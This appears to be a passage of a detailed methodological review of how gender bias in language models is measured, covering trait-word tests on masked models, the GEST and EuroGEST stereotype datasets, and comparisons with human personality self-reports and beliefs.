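Weights can also distort R². The software estimates the remaining variance for a sentence with a weight of 1, and the formula that Stoffel and colleagues give for R² doesn't adjust for other weights. Suppose the bias score is 0.40, every sentence has a pseudo-perplexity of 10, and the remaining variance is 4. The true share explained by gender is 0.04 / 4.04, or just under 0.01, which counts as unbiased. With weights of 0.1, the software estimates the remaining variance as 0.4, and the same formula gives 0.04 / 0.44, or 0.09, a medium effect. If the software applies this formula unchanged, the published effect sizes could be too high, and models with different typical pseudo-perplexities, including ALBERT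 and DistilBERT above, would not be comparable.

The researchers report one finding that supports considering pseudo-perplexity. They grouped the conscientiousness sentences for RoBERTa-large by pseudo-perplexity, from 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and so on. All four groups below 20 showed a significant gender difference, but few of those above 20 did. The researchers conclude that gender bias appears mainly in the most common ways of expressing a trait.

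This is plausible, but the groups with low pseudo-perplexity also contain more sentences, which makes it easier for a difference to reach significance. The average bias score was −0.95 in the first four groups, compared with −0.77 for all sentences, but the average effect size was slightly lower, at 0.051 compared with 0.059. Common gendered words are also probably more frequent in these groups, so the change may be due to the words rather than to how natural the sentences are. In BERT-large, restricting the test to seven common pairs lowered the bias scores. The finding covers one dimension in one model, and the test is worth repeating with the same gendered words in every group.

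### A result that is not significant

Failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none. A bias score of 0.3 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8 is compatible with no difference, but also with a trait that raises the probability of masculine words 2.2 times as much as that of feminine words. Small or noisy tests are more likely to miss a real difference, so counting every non-significant score as unbiased would make biased models more likely to pass them. To support a claim of no bias, a researcher would have to choose a difference small enough to ignore and show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero.

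Shrestha and colleagues' reanalysis of CrowS-Pairs shows how much this can matter. They first reproduced the usual percentage of stereotypical preferences (50% is neutral) for RoBERTa-large, then applied a mixed-effects model to the individual sentence scores. The table shows four of the nine categories. The last column, which is not part of their analysis, shows how many standard errors the percentage is from 50%, treating each pair as independent.

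| Category | Pairs | Stereotypical version preferred | Average difference in score | Standard errors above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 516 | 64.15% | 0.59 | 6.4 |
| Gender | 262 | 58.78% | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Religion | 105 | 73.33% | 1.04 | 4.8 |
| Disability | 60 | 70.00% | 1.41 | 3.1 |

The average difference was not significant in any category, and the researchers conclude that the model shows no bias. But the percentages are more than two standard errors above 50% in all nine categories, which would be very unlikely if the model had no preference.

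This is mostly because the analysis has no random effect for the pair, even though each sentence in CrowS-Pairs has a partner that differs in only a few words. It only sorts sentences into short, medium and long. If three pairs had log-likelihood scores of −20 and −21, −45 and −46, and −80 and −81, the stereotypical version would score exactly 1 higher each time. An analysis that ignores the pairs would compare two groups with almost the same average and wide variation within each, so it would not detect this consistent difference.

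Omitting a random effect can therefore cause false positives or false negatives. As Barr and colleagues explain, unmodelled variation makes false positives more likely when it is confounded with the effect of interest, as with gendered words. It makes real effects harder to detect when it affects both conditions equally, as with the sentence pairs.

Shrestha and colleagues are right that the percentage ignores the size of the differences. A model that scores the stereotypical version only slightly higher in every pair would get 100%. For gender, the average difference of 0.11 corresponds to the shared words being only about 1.12 times as probable in the stereotypical version. It is fair to conclude that RoBERTa-large has a detectable but, on average, small preference for the stereotypical versions in the gender pairs. Analyzing the differences within pairs would show how consistent and how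 large the preference is.

### What zero should mean

A significance test compares the bias score with zero, but zero can be defined in several ways. The balanced professions in the replication lean towards men by 0.41, although about as many women as men work in them. If this were the neutral point, the mostly male professions would lean towards men by 0.59 and the mostly female ones towards women by 1.24. The link between women and mostly female professions would then look about twice as strong as the link between men and mostly male ones, whereas the male link looks slightly stronger in the uncorrected scores. Traits have no balanced group that could provide a neutral point in this way.

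Another option is to start from sentences that should be neutral, as Belem and colleagues did in their test, UnStereoEval. They had ChatGPT write sentences around words with little link to either gender, then removed any sentence containing a word with a stronger link. Six people checked samples and, on average, judged 97% of the sentences neutral. The 28 models were still neutral on at most 41% of the short sentences.

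The cut-off for neutrality, a probability ratio of 1.65, is a choice, as the researchers acknowledge, and a stricter or looser one would change the percentages. It also doesn't quite match how they selected the sentences. In their strictest set, a word's association with "she" could differ from its association with "he" by up to 0.65. If this is in natural logarithms, a single word at the limit corresponds to a factor of 1.9, already outside the neutral range, and several weakly linked words in one sentence could add up to more. But tightening the limit changed the share of neutral short sentences by at most 1.33 percentage points, so such words are probably not the main reason sentences fall outside the neutral range.

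The general frequency of "he" and "she" cannot explain everything either, because the direction of the preference depends on the sentences. The table gives the percentage of sentences where a model favoured the feminine version minus the percentage where it favoured the masculine one. WinoBias is an older test about people in various occupations. Belem and colleagues also removed sentences with strongly gendered words from it.

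| Model | Short generated sentences | WinoBias sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | +21 | −55 |
| MPT 30B | +58 | −72 |
| Llama-2 70B | −27 | −65 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −52 | −63 |

Pythia was trained on the Pile, where "he" appears in far more documents than "she", but it favours the feminine version of the short sentences. One possible reason is that "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", which could make it more probable in some positions. A preference measured on one set of neutral sentences is not a reliable zero for a different set, so a baseline for trait sentences should use the same templates and gendered words as those sentences.

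The neutrality rule also differs from the R² rule in that it applies to each sentence separately. If a model makes "he" ten times as probable in half the sentences and "she" ten times as probable in the other half, the average difference is zero. The model would be unbiased by the R² rule, but it wouldn't be neutral on any sentence. A model that makes "he" exactly 1.5 times as probable in every sentence would be neutral on all of them, even though gender would explain all the variation between the two versions. The average is a better measure of a general lean, while the share of neutral sentences is a better measure of how often gender makes a noticeable difference.

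Taking absolute values before averaging also stops opposite preferences from cancelling out, but random variation alone then gives a positive result, so zero is no longer the right point of comparison. *PowerBench* deals with this by comparing the absolute bias with the value expected if every change were equally likely to go either way. For example, if changing one detail in the prompts alters ten of a model's answers, the expected imbalance between the two directions is about 2.5 answers. Tests that average the absolute gender scores of many occupations or traits need a similar correction.

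For traits, the average over many trait words may be the most useful zero, just as it may be a better baseline than the prior. When Shrestha and colleagues added negative trait words to the test of RoBERTa-large and reversed the sign of their scores, significant differences of more than negligible size remained in only one dimension. A general tilt towards women after any description of character, flattering or not, would produce this result, because it cancels out when "kind" and "unkind" count in opposite directions. However, the weights complicate this interpretation, because in the dimensions where the difference disappeared, the negative sentences had a pseudo-perplexity 43% to 91% lower than the positive ones, which gives them roughly 2 to 11 times as much weight.

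*Machine individuality* (2026) shows how a researcher could separate such a tilt from more specific links. It divides the variation in several language models' word ratings into four parts: agreement between models about a word, a model's tendency to give high or low ratings overall, a model's distinctive rating of a particular word, and noise between repeated ratings. In a trait test, the overall tendency would correspond to a shift towards one gender across all traits, and the distinctive rating to an extra link between that gender and, say, empathy. Fitting all nine dimensions in a single analysis would let a researcher estimate both. The specific link is closer to what people usually mean by a gender stereotype about character.

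## Results in masked models, compared with human data

Shrestha and colleagues tested seven masked models: the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, plus DistilBERT. The table shows their bias scores for five of the nine dimensions. Positive scores point towards men and negative ones towards women. The last column shows how many of the nine dimensions meet the researchers' definition of bias, which is a significant score with an effect size (R²) of at least 0.01.

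| Model | Empathy | Agreeableness | Emotional stability | Serenity | Extraversion | Biased dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | −0.19 | −0.16 | −0.21 | −0.47 | −0.26 | 0 |
| ALBERT-large | −0.30 | −0.36 | −0.56 | −0.35 | −0.38 | 0 |
| DistilBERT | −0.37 | −0.05 | −0.21 | −0.36 | −0.25 | 6 |
| BERT-base | −0.36 | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.33 | −0.28 | 1 |
| RoBERTa-base | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.08 | −0.43 | −0.39 | 3 |
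| BERT-large | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.01 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 8 |
| RoBERTa-large | −0.70 | −0.77 | −0.26 | −1.08 | −0.86 | 8 |

Neither ALBERT model counts as biased between men and women on any dimension, partly because their scores vary so much between sentences. The other base models have at most small effects. BERT-base has only one, for empathy, and it barely reaches the threshold.

BERT-large and RoBERTa-large each show bias on eight dimensions. All of BERT-large's effects are small, and openness falls just below the threshold. RoBERTa-large has the only two medium effects, for serenity (R² of 0.127) and extraversion (0.104), but its score for emotional stability is negligible. If the logarithms are natural, a serenity score of −1.08 means that words such as "patient" raise the probability of feminine words about 2.9 times as much as they raise the probability of masculine words.

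These scores are low compared with those in earlier studies of masked models, which reported bias scores from 0.16 to 5.6. BERT-base links gender much more strongly with jobs than with character. It scored as high as 1.00 for professions in the researchers' own replication, but none of its trait scores is further from zero than −0.36.

Among the seven models, larger ones tend to be more biased. Ranking them by number of parameters, from ALBERT-base with 12 million to RoBERTa-large with 355 million, gives the same order as ranking them by bias, except that DistilBERT and BERT-base swap places. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that larger models may capture more complex patterns in the text, but do not claim that size is the cause. BERT-base and BERT-large don't fit this explanation well. They learned from the same text, but the average score over the nine dimensions is −0.24 for BERT-base and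 +0.70 for BERT-large. If BERT-large had simply learned the same associations more fully, its scores should have been further towards women than BERT-base's.

### One shift or nine associations

BERT-large leans towards men on all nine dimensions, while RoBERTa-large, BERT-base and DistilBERT lean towards women on all nine. Across the six models other than BERT-large, 49 of the 54 scores lean towards women.

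This pattern is odd for stereotypes about character. The trait words include "tidy", "assertive", "forgiving" and "unemotional", and a person with conventional ideas about gender would associate some with men and others with women. A simpler explanation is that each model shifts towards one gender whenever the sentence reveals any adjective that describes a person. An imperfect prior could produce such a shift.

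A model's nine scores are also not independent, because they all use the same templates and the same 94 pairs of gendered words. Anything unusual about a word such as "governess" or a phrase such as "is known for" therefore affects all nine.

Subtracting each model's average score gives a rough estimate of the associations specific to each trait. After this subtraction, emotional stability is the trait furthest towards men in both BERT-large (+0.31) and RoBERTa-large (+0.42), while serenity is towards women in both (−0.23 and −0.40). Agreeableness is 0.09 towards women in each. But empathy, perhaps the trait with the most familiar stereotype, is 0.29 towards men in BERT-large and almost exactly average in RoBERTa-large. Across the nine dimensions, the two models' scores correlate at about 0.41, which could easily be chance with so few points. The models may have some trait-specific associations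 in addition to the general shift, but these are much weaker than the published scores suggest.

A better design would include control sentences. *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models* (2022) compared the probabilities of male and female subjects in prompts about mental health and in control prompts about other matters. RoBERTa favoured female subjects in the mental-health prompts, and the gap was significantly larger than in the control prompts, so a general preference for women cannot explain all of it. The preference reversed in prompts about how dangerous people with mental illness are, where masculine words had an average probability of 0.18 and feminine words 0.11. A trait test could use "my father is tall" or "my father is at home" as controls.

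### Adding negative words

The check with negative words on RoBERTa-large comes close to such a control. Shrestha and colleagues gave each trait word an antonym, reversed the sign of the antonyms' scores and left out the two templates that only suit praise. If the model had a separate gender association for each trait, the combined scores should have stayed close to the scores for positive words, but most of them fell nearly to zero.

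| Dimension | Positive words | Positive and negative words | Implied score for negative words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | −0.52 | −0.08 | +0.04 to −0.17 |
| Agreeableness | −0.70 | −0.01 | −0.05 to −0.38 |
| Emotional stability | −0.17 | +0.19 | −0.22 to −0.40 |
| Serenity | −1.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 to −0.44 |
| Extraversion | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.01 to −0.32 |
| Resourcefulness | −0.75 | −0.40 | about −0.34 |

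The last column is a rough calculation from the other figures. The combined score is approximately a weighted average of the positive words' score and the negative words' reversed score. In the dimensions where the bias disappeared, the negative sentences carried roughly 2 to 11 times as much weight as the positive ones. For resourcefulness, the positive sentences carried about twice as much weight as the negative ones.

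The researchers attribute the result to these weights. They argue that negative sentences are more common, perhaps because about half of RoBERTa's training text is news. As support, they cite resourcefulness, the only dimension where positive sentences were more common and the only one where a bias remained. But a heavier weight only gives the negative words more influence, and does not explain why those words' scores do not lean the opposite way.

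The implied score for the negative words of agreeableness is below zero at every weight in the range. It would be about +0.70 if RoBERTa-large linked kindness with women and unkindness with men equally strongly. The negative words of the other dimensions in the table also have implied scores that are negative or very close to zero. Even in resourcefulness, the supposed exception, the negative words seem to lean towards women, and the remaining bias comes mostly from the extra weight on the positive words. The figures therefore fit the idea that praise and blame shift the model in the same direction, at least in part.

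No separate score is reported for the negative words. With one, preferably unweighted, half the sum of the positive and negative scores would give the general shift, and half their difference would give the link with the trait. For agreeableness, a negative score of −0.70 would mean that the whole effect is a general shift. A score of zero would mean a general shift of −0.35 and a trait link of −0.35, which is still an association but half as strong as the published one.

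Words for emotional instability seem to lean further towards women than words for emotional stability do, which matches the old stereotype of the emotional woman. This difference is hard to see in the main test because the general shift in RoBERTa-large makes "calm" look slightly feminine as well.

### What men and women report about themselves

Psychologists mostly measure personality by asking people to describe themselves. Lippa (2010), in *Gender Differences in Personality and Interests*, summarised two meta-analyses and three cross-cultural studies. The largest differences in the Big Five were in agreeableness (d = 0.40) and neuroticism (d = 0.34), with women higher on both. The d value is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.40 means the scores of men and women overlap by about 84%, and a randomly chosen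 woman is more agreeable than a randomly chosen man 61% of the time.

*Gender differences in personality across the ten aspects of the Big Five* (Weisberg, DeYoung and Hirsh, 2011) found a similar pattern in 2,643 people, most of them in North America. Women scored higher than men on agreeableness and neuroticism and slightly higher on extraversion, with no significant difference in conscientiousness or openness. The table compares these results with those of the two most biased models. It shows women's higher neuroticism as higher emotional stability in men.

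| Dimension | Higher in self-reports | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Women | Men (0.61) | Women (−0.77) |
| Emotional stability | Men | Men (1.01) | Negligible (−0.26) |
| Extraversion | Women, slightly | Men (0.71) | Women (−0.86) |
| Conscientiousness | Neither | Men (0.64) | Women (−0.77) |
| Openness | Neither | Negligible (0.35) | Women (−0.61) |

Shrestha and colleagues report some alignment with psychological findings, for agreeableness in RoBERTa-large and for emotional stability in BERT-large. But in self-reports, women score higher on agreeableness and men on emotional stability. A model that leans towards the same gender for every adjective will therefore always match one of the two, so a single match in each model is no evidence that either has learned how men and women differ. The difference between a model's scores on the two dimensions is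 more informative, because a lean shared by all adjectives cancels out. BERT-large places agreeableness 0.40 further towards women than emotional stability, and RoBERTa-large 0.51 further, which agrees with the human pattern. In the other five models the gap is at most 0.20, and in four of them it is in the opposite direction to the human one.

The researchers also see general agreement between the models and the human data on the remaining three dimensions, where psychologists find little or no gender difference and the models' effects are mostly small. However, RoBERTa-large fits poorly because its strongest Big Five effect is for extraversion, where the human difference is small.

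They describe the human difference in emotional stability as medium and BERT-large's as small, but these labels come from different scales. A d of 0.34 corresponds to an R² of about 0.03 when the groups are equal in size, slightly less than BERT-large's 0.041. The two R² values still aren't comparable, because the human value refers to variation between people and BERT-large's to variation between sentences.

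Averages for whole traits can also hide differences within them. Weisberg and colleagues divided each Big Five trait into two aspects. Within extraversion, women scored higher on enthusiasm and men on assertiveness. Within openness, women scored higher on openness to experience in the narrower sense and men on intellect. The trait lists in the model test mix these aspects, with "talkative" and "assertive" both under extraversion, and "creative" and "intelligent" both under openness. A model that had learned the human pattern would associate some words in each list with women and others with men, and these associations would largely cancel out in the average. Scores for each word would show whether any of the seven models does this.

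The aspects also allow a rough comparison with human data for character. Shrestha and colleagues did not make one because psychologists have done little research on gender using the same four dimensions. Compassion, an aspect of agreeableness, covers warmth and empathy, and orderliness resembles order. Women scored higher on both aspects. RoBERTa-large also leans towards women on the two matching character dimensions, but more weakly on order (−0.30) than on any other character dimension. BERT-large leans towards men on both.

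More recent research confirms that the differences are modest and shows how much they vary between countries. In *Speaking of gender*, Roxana Hofmann and René Mõttus analysed questionnaires completed in English by 755,307 people from 122 countries. Dolan (2026) reports in *Highly gendered languages are linked to larger personality differences* that the two had previously estimated an average correlation between gender and the Big Five of 0.05 in Thailand, 0.11 in the United States and 0.22 in Bulgaria. In the United States, gender therefore explains about 1% of the variation in a typical trait, compared with about 45% of the variation in height.

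Hofmann and Mõttus also found that personality differences were larger in countries where the dominant language is more gendered, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.59. They measured how gendered a language is partly by how close its personality words are to words such as "man" and "woman" in word embeddings. Associations in text thus correspond to how people describe themselves, at least across countries. The study cannot show whether language shapes the self-descriptions or reflects existing differences, or whether something else affects both.

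### What people believe about men and women

People's beliefs about men and women are a more natural comparison for a language model than self-reports, because the model learns from text whose writers describe men and women as they see them. *Personality, Beliefs, and Behavior*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, lists some popular beliefs: women want relationships and seek connection, while men are poor communicators who protect their partners. Weisberg and colleagues note that many people believe the differences are very large, whereas the measured differences are small to moderate.

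These beliefs also assign different traits to men and women, as do the GEST dataset's stereotypes that women are empathetic and men are rational. BERT-large leans towards men on empathy, which contradicts both the stereotype and the self-reports. RoBERTa-large's lean towards women agrees with both, but a general shift towards women would also produce it.

A proper test would compare the model's score for each of the 82 trait words with people's ratings of how typical the trait is of men and of women. Garg and colleagues made a similar comparison for word embeddings. A general shift in the model's scores would not affect a correlation across words.

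### Questionnaires with names and pronouns

In *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Graham Caron and Shashank Srivastava tested BERT and GPT-2 another way, by having them fill in a personality questionnaire about a man or a woman. The model filled the gap in each of 50 statements about a named person with "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always". BERT's answer was the word with the highest probability in the gap, while GPT-2's was the word that made the whole sentence most probable. The name is the same in all five versions of a sentence, so its frequency does not affect the choice.

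The table gives the average scores for the male and female names, as percentiles of a human population of about a million people.

| Trait | BERT, male names | BERT, female names | GPT-2, male names | GPT-2, female names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 31 | 35 | 50 | 42 |
| Agreeableness | 29 | 34 | 16 | 19 |
| Conscientiousness | 49 | 68 | 59 | 64 |
| Emotional stability | 47 | 56 | 35 | 43 |
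| Openness | 39 | 39 | 33 | 28 |

Caron and Srivastava point out that women's higher scores on agreeableness and conscientiousness agree with psychological research, while their higher scores on emotional stability contradict it. They consider the samples too small for firm conclusions. The agreement on conscientiousness is also doubtful, because that trait has the largest gap in the table, while Weisberg and colleagues found no significant gender difference in it.

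The scoring of the questionnaire could explain part of the result for emotional stability. Eight of the trait's ten items describe instability, for example getting stressed easily, so "never" raises the score on these eight and lowers it on the other two. If female names moved every answer one step towards "never", emotional stability would rise by 6 points out of 40, while agreeableness and conscientiousness would each fall by 2 and openness by 4. The actual gap in emotional stability is about 2 points in each model, so a third of a step would be enough to produce it. This can't be the whole explanation, because agreeableness and conscientiousness also rose. Comparing the names on the two positively worded items alone would help to separate a general shift towards "never" from an association between female names and emotional stability. Weisberg and colleagues used scales that balance positive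 and negative items, which largely cancels such shifts, much as adding antonyms did for RoBERTa-large.

*AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) used a questionnaire with existing male and female versions. Its 57 items describe a person's values, as in "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her". The researchers tested six English-language models related to BERT and measured how strongly each model predicted that an item implied each possible answer. Most differences between the "he" and "she" versions were small. The largest was in DeBERTa, which scored noticeably higher on achievement in the male version.

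Values concern what a person finds important, so this result is weak evidence about personality traits. Pellert and colleagues also used a Big Five questionnaire, but only to profile the models themselves, without male and female versions. The finding that models rate women as more emotionally stable therefore rests on Caron and Srivastava's 40 names and two early models. BERT-base's likelihood score for emotional stability also leans towards women, but only negligibly.

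### Whether a model that matches reality is biased

Shrestha and colleagues ask whether a model's link between agreeableness and women would be a bias or an observation if it were exactly as strong as in the self-reports, but they leave the question open. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, a later paper by Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), describes the disagreement between computer scientists and psychologists more precisely. Shrestha and Srinivasan write that psychologists also treat unequal associations as bias, but not when the associations accurately describe reality.

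The case for equality is strongest when a system judges individuals. A d of 0.40 means that gender explains about 4% of the variation in agreeableness, so an employer who knew nothing else about an applicant could reduce the average squared error of a guess by about 4% by considering gender, and by less after reading the application. But every man who is more agreeable than average for men would start with a lower estimate than an equally agreeable woman. For most uses in hiring, the small gain in accuracy doesn't justify this disadvantage.

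Shrestha and Srinivasan, who have other uses in mind, defend accuracy on the grounds that a model that does not reflect reality is likely to produce misleading information, and that equal treatment is undesirable in medicine when the risk of a disease depends on sex. Their argument is convincing for questions about groups. If someone asks whether women on average describe themselves as more agreeable than men do, the right answer is yes, slightly. But "my father is kind" describes one man, and population averages don't affect whether it is true.

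Their own proposal is to define bias as the distance from a distribution that the user chooses. For each of 225 professions, they convert a model's association scores into shares for men and women, and compare these with a target using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

distance = ½ × Σ target share × log (target share / model share)

The distance is summed over men and women. Dental assistants in the United States, for example, are 8% men and 92% women. A model that gives the two equal shares has a distance of 0 from an equal target and 0.21 from the workforce figures. A model that matches the workforce has a distance of 0 from those figures and 0.31 from equality. Each model is therefore unbiased by one standard and clearly biased by the other. Similarly, the generative models tested showed no bias relative to the equal target but a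 notable bias relative to the workforce figures. Three masked models, DistilBERT and the two versions of BERT, were biased by both standards. Further training brought these three almost to equality but removed only 30% to 75% of their distance from the workforce figures.

The proposal has the advantage of making researchers state which standard they are using. One difficulty is that the masked models' shares come from scores corrected for a prior. If the prior favours "he" over "she" by 2.5 to 1, a model with corrected shares of 8% for "he" and 92% for "she" would still give "he" about 18% of the two pronouns' combined probability, so its predictions would not match the workforce even though its corrected shares did.

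Shrestha and Srinivasan chose professions because official statistics provide a target for the scores. For traits, a researcher would have to construct one. With a d of 0.40, if people called everyone more agreeable than average "kind", the word would apply to 58% of women and 42% of men, and the accurate bias score would be −0.32. If they reserved "kind" for roughly the most agreeable tenth, it would apply to 14% of women and 7% of men, and the accurate score would be −0.70. RoBERTa-large's score of −0.77 would be far too large in magnitude by the first standard and nearly right by the second, even though much of it may have nothing to do with agreeableness.

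The target would also depend on the population. Weisberg and colleagues found that the gap in agreeableness was larger among older people, and larger among White than Asian participants. The gap in neuroticism shrank with age and seemed to reverse. *Linking gender differences with gender equality*, a review of research across countries, reports larger gaps in agreeableness in more gender-equal countries, mainly because men there score lower, but no such link for neuroticism. Change over time may be a smaller problem. *Two decades of U.S. data challenge an evolutionary explanation* (Dolan, 2026) describes two long-running American studies in which psychological differences between men and women stayed the same or, in a few cases, shrank.

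Self-reports may not be the right kind of data. Men in Weisberg and colleagues' study described themselves as more compassionate in the laboratory than online, possibly to make a better impression. Men also scored higher than women on intellect, although differences in general intelligence are negligible. The researchers attribute the higher scores to men's greater confidence. A model trained to match these averages would reproduce men's higher opinion of their own intellect as if it were a real difference in intellect.

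## Results in generative models, and why two designs disagree

Two likelihood tests of Llama 3.1 8B gave conflicting results. Shrestha and colleagues put adjectives such as "kind" into templates and found no bias between men and women on any of nine trait dimensions. Rowe and colleagues tested 24 generative models, including Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences that express gender stereotypes, and report stereotypical preferences in all of them. The two tests use different sentences, score different parts of them and make different comparisons, so both results could be correct.

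### Guessing the speaker's gender

The stereotype sentences come from GEST, a dataset by Pikuliak and colleagues. Its 3,565 sentences cover seven stereotypes about women and nine about men, with roughly 200 to 250 sentences per stereotype. Several stereotypes concern character. "I provided him with a compassionate and empathetic presence" belongs to "women are empathetic and caring", "I couldn't handle my feelings" to "women are emotional and irrational", and "I wanted to see more data" to "men are rational". Others concern beauty, strength or sex.

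A generative model reads the quoted sentence first and then predicts "he" or "she" or, in a second frame, "man" or "woman". The score for a sentence is the masculine probability divided by the feminine one. For each stereotype, they take the geometric mean of these ratios, which treats 2 and 0.5 as equally far from 1. They then average over the male and the female stereotypes in the same way and divide:

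stereotype rate = average ratio for male stereotypes / average ratio for female stereotypes

A rate of 1 means that the type of stereotype makes no difference on average. If a model generally gives "he" a higher probability, both averages rise by the same factor, so the effect cancels out. The words of the quoted sentence don't enter the score, because the same words come before either pronoun.

All 22 generative models had a rate above 1. The average ratio was 1.16 for male stereotypes and 0.96 for female ones, which gives a rate of about 1.21. The effect is small in any one sentence. If "he" and "she" were the only options, a typical model would give "he" a probability of about 54% after a male stereotype and 49% after a female one.

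The averages hide larger differences between stereotypes. The table shows the ratios for Pythia 12B, one of the larger models in the test.

| Stereotype | "he" / "she" | "man" / "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Women are beautiful | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Women are neat and diligent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Women are empathetic and caring | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Women are emotional and irrational | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Women are weak | 1.15 | 1.12 |
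| Men are sexual | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| Men are providers | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Men are self-confident | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| Men are strong | 1.27 | 1.38 |
| Men are leaders | 1.41 | 1.32 |
| Men are rational | 1.43 | 1.27 |

Pikuliak and colleagues warn against reading a single ratio as a preference, because it also reflects how common "he" and "she" are in general. The 1.07 for emotional women is therefore meaningful in comparison with the much higher 1.43 for rational men, and does not by itself show that the model links emotion with men. The ratio of "he" to "she" is about 1.3 times as high after a sentence about being rational as after one about being emotional. The factor is about 1.2 for self-confidence compared with empathy, and about 1.7 for leadership compared with beauty.

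Two stereotypes do not fit the pattern. "Women are weak" is slightly more masculine than "men are providers" in both frames. "Men are sexual" is the second most feminine of all 16 stereotypes when the choice is between "he" and "she", but is closer to the middle when it is between "man" and "woman". Pikuliak and colleagues suggest that this is because text often sexualises women. If so, the model has learned a stereotype of women as sexual, rather than the one about men that the sentences express.

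### EuroGEST and its scores

Rowe and colleagues' EuroGEST dataset extends GEST to 30 languages, including English. Many of these languages mark the speaker's gender within the sentence. For example, "I gave up easily without a fight" needs "arreso" in Italian if the speaker is a man and "arresa" if she is a woman. To find such cases, the researchers put each English sentence after "The man said" and "The woman said", machine-translated both versions and compared the results. They treated identical translations as neutral, and translations that differed by up to two letters in one word as a gendered pair. Neutral sentences still needed a frame such as "he said" or "the woman said" to indicate the speaker's gender.

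The dataset has about 71,000 sentences. Roughly 56,000 are neutral and 15,000 gendered, according to the poster by Rowe and colleagues. Expert translators checked 100 sentences per language and judged the gender labels correct in 95.9% of cases. The first published experiments left out Maltese, where only 85% of the labels were correct, and Turkish, where neither frame worked.

The scoring differs from GEST. Rowe and colleagues start with the average log-likelihood of each whole version, where n is its number of tokens:

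L = (1 / n) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

This is the average loss with the sign changed. The masculine score is the masculine version's share of the two resulting probabilities:

masculine score = exp(L_masculine) / [exp(L_masculine) + exp(L_feminine)]

A score of 0.5 means the two versions are equally likely. The stereotype rate is again the average for male stereotypes divided by the average for female ones, and 1 is neutral.

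The masculine-score formula printed in the later version of the paper appears to have its sign reversed, so it would give the feminine share if taken literally. The formula above follows the paper's verbal description and agrees with its finding that male stereotypes receive higher masculine scores.

A bigger question is whether the scores were averaged over all n tokens. In Swedish, the model Aya 8B had an average masculine score of 0.21 for female stereotypes with the pronoun frame, so the feminine share was about 3.8 times the masculine one. If that were an average over a ten-token sentence, the whole feminine sentence would have to be more than 500,000 times (3.8 to the tenth power) as probable as the masculine one. That seems implausible, because the two sentences differ only in the Swedish words for "he" and "she". A factor of 3.8 is believable for the pronoun alone, or for the whole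 sentence without the division. The calculation may therefore have covered fewer tokens than the description suggests. Both the sign and the division are worth checking in the released code before comparing these scores with those from another test.

The stereotype rates from GEST and EuroGEST are on different scales, because GEST divides ratios and EuroGEST divides shares. For English pronouns, Aya 8B's average masculine score was 0.43 for female stereotypes and 0.57 for male ones, which gives a rate of 1.33 by EuroGEST's method but about 1.8 by GEST's. EuroGEST's rate also depends on how high the scores are overall. In Swedish, the scores were 0.21 and 0.38, so the gap was only slightly larger than in English (0.17 instead of 0.14), but the rate was 1.81.

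### The strongest associations

Rowe and colleagues ranked all 16 stereotypes by masculine score in the official languages of the European Union except Maltese. They used EuroLLM, Salamandra and Teuken, three models designed for these languages. Beauty, empathy and neatness were most strongly associated with women, and toughness, professionalism, leadership and strength with men.

As in GEST, the sentences for "women are weak", "men are providers" and "men are sexual" were neutral or leaned against the stereotype. Individual languages also had exceptions. In all three models, sentences about childish men leaned feminine in Czech, and those about sociable women leaned masculine in Greek.

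Ranking makes sense because the overall level of the scores depends heavily on the wording. In French, for instance, the masculine frame "dit l'homme" contains a shortened article and an apostrophe, while "dit la femme" does not. The researchers point out that this may make the masculine version less probable whatever the quotation says. A constant effect like this changes the scores for every stereotype in the language but leaves their order mostly unchanged.

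Ranks do not show how large the differences are. The most masculine stereotype gets the same rank whether it exceeds the next by a factor of 1.01 or 10. The agreement between languages also counts for less than 23 separate confirmations would, because the sentences are translations of the same English originals and the models learned all the languages together. It is good evidence that the results do not depend on the English words "he" and "she", but weaker evidence that each culture's own writing contains these stereotypes.

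### Larger models and instruction tuning

Pikuliak and colleagues found higher stereotype rates in larger models, but the GPT-2 models had higher rates than Pythia models of similar size. Phi-1, trained only on text about programming, had an unusually low rate for its size.

Rowe and colleagues made a cleaner comparison of five sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They estimated each model's default preference in each language by averaging the masculine scores of seven male and seven female stereotypes. They then measured how far each stereotype departed from this default, so that a general preference for masculine forms would not be counted as a stereotype. Larger models again showed stronger stereotypes.

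Part of this increase may come from better use of context. A model that ignored the quotation would give "he" the same probability after every sentence and have a rate of 1. The range of sizes is also narrow by current standards, so the trend may not continue in the largest models.

Instruction tuning does not reliably lower the scores either. In GEST, instruction-tuned models had higher stereotype rates than base models. Pikuliak and colleagues call this surprising, because developers often use such training to make models less harmful. In EuroGEST, the effect varied, but the tuned version was often more stereotypical.

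This may be because instruction tuning makes a model's probabilities more extreme in general. If it multiplied every log ratio by 1.5, a stereotype rate of 1.21 would rise to 1.33 without any new association between words and gender. Researchers could test this by checking whether the ratios between words unrelated to gender, such as "today" and "yesterday", change by a similar amount.

Both teams also tested the tuned models on plain text, without a chatbot's system prompts and conversation format. A tuned model may answer carefully when asked about men and women but still continue a quotation with a stereotypical pronoun. GenderBench's *Gest* instead uses the same sentences in a multiple-choice question, which tests the opinions a model expresses.

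### Gaps within traits and contrasts between them

Shrestha and colleagues compared masculine and feminine sentences within each trait dimension, whereas GEST and EuroGEST compare stereotypes with each other. If a model favoured feminine sentences by the same amount for every trait, the first method could show nine biases and the second none.

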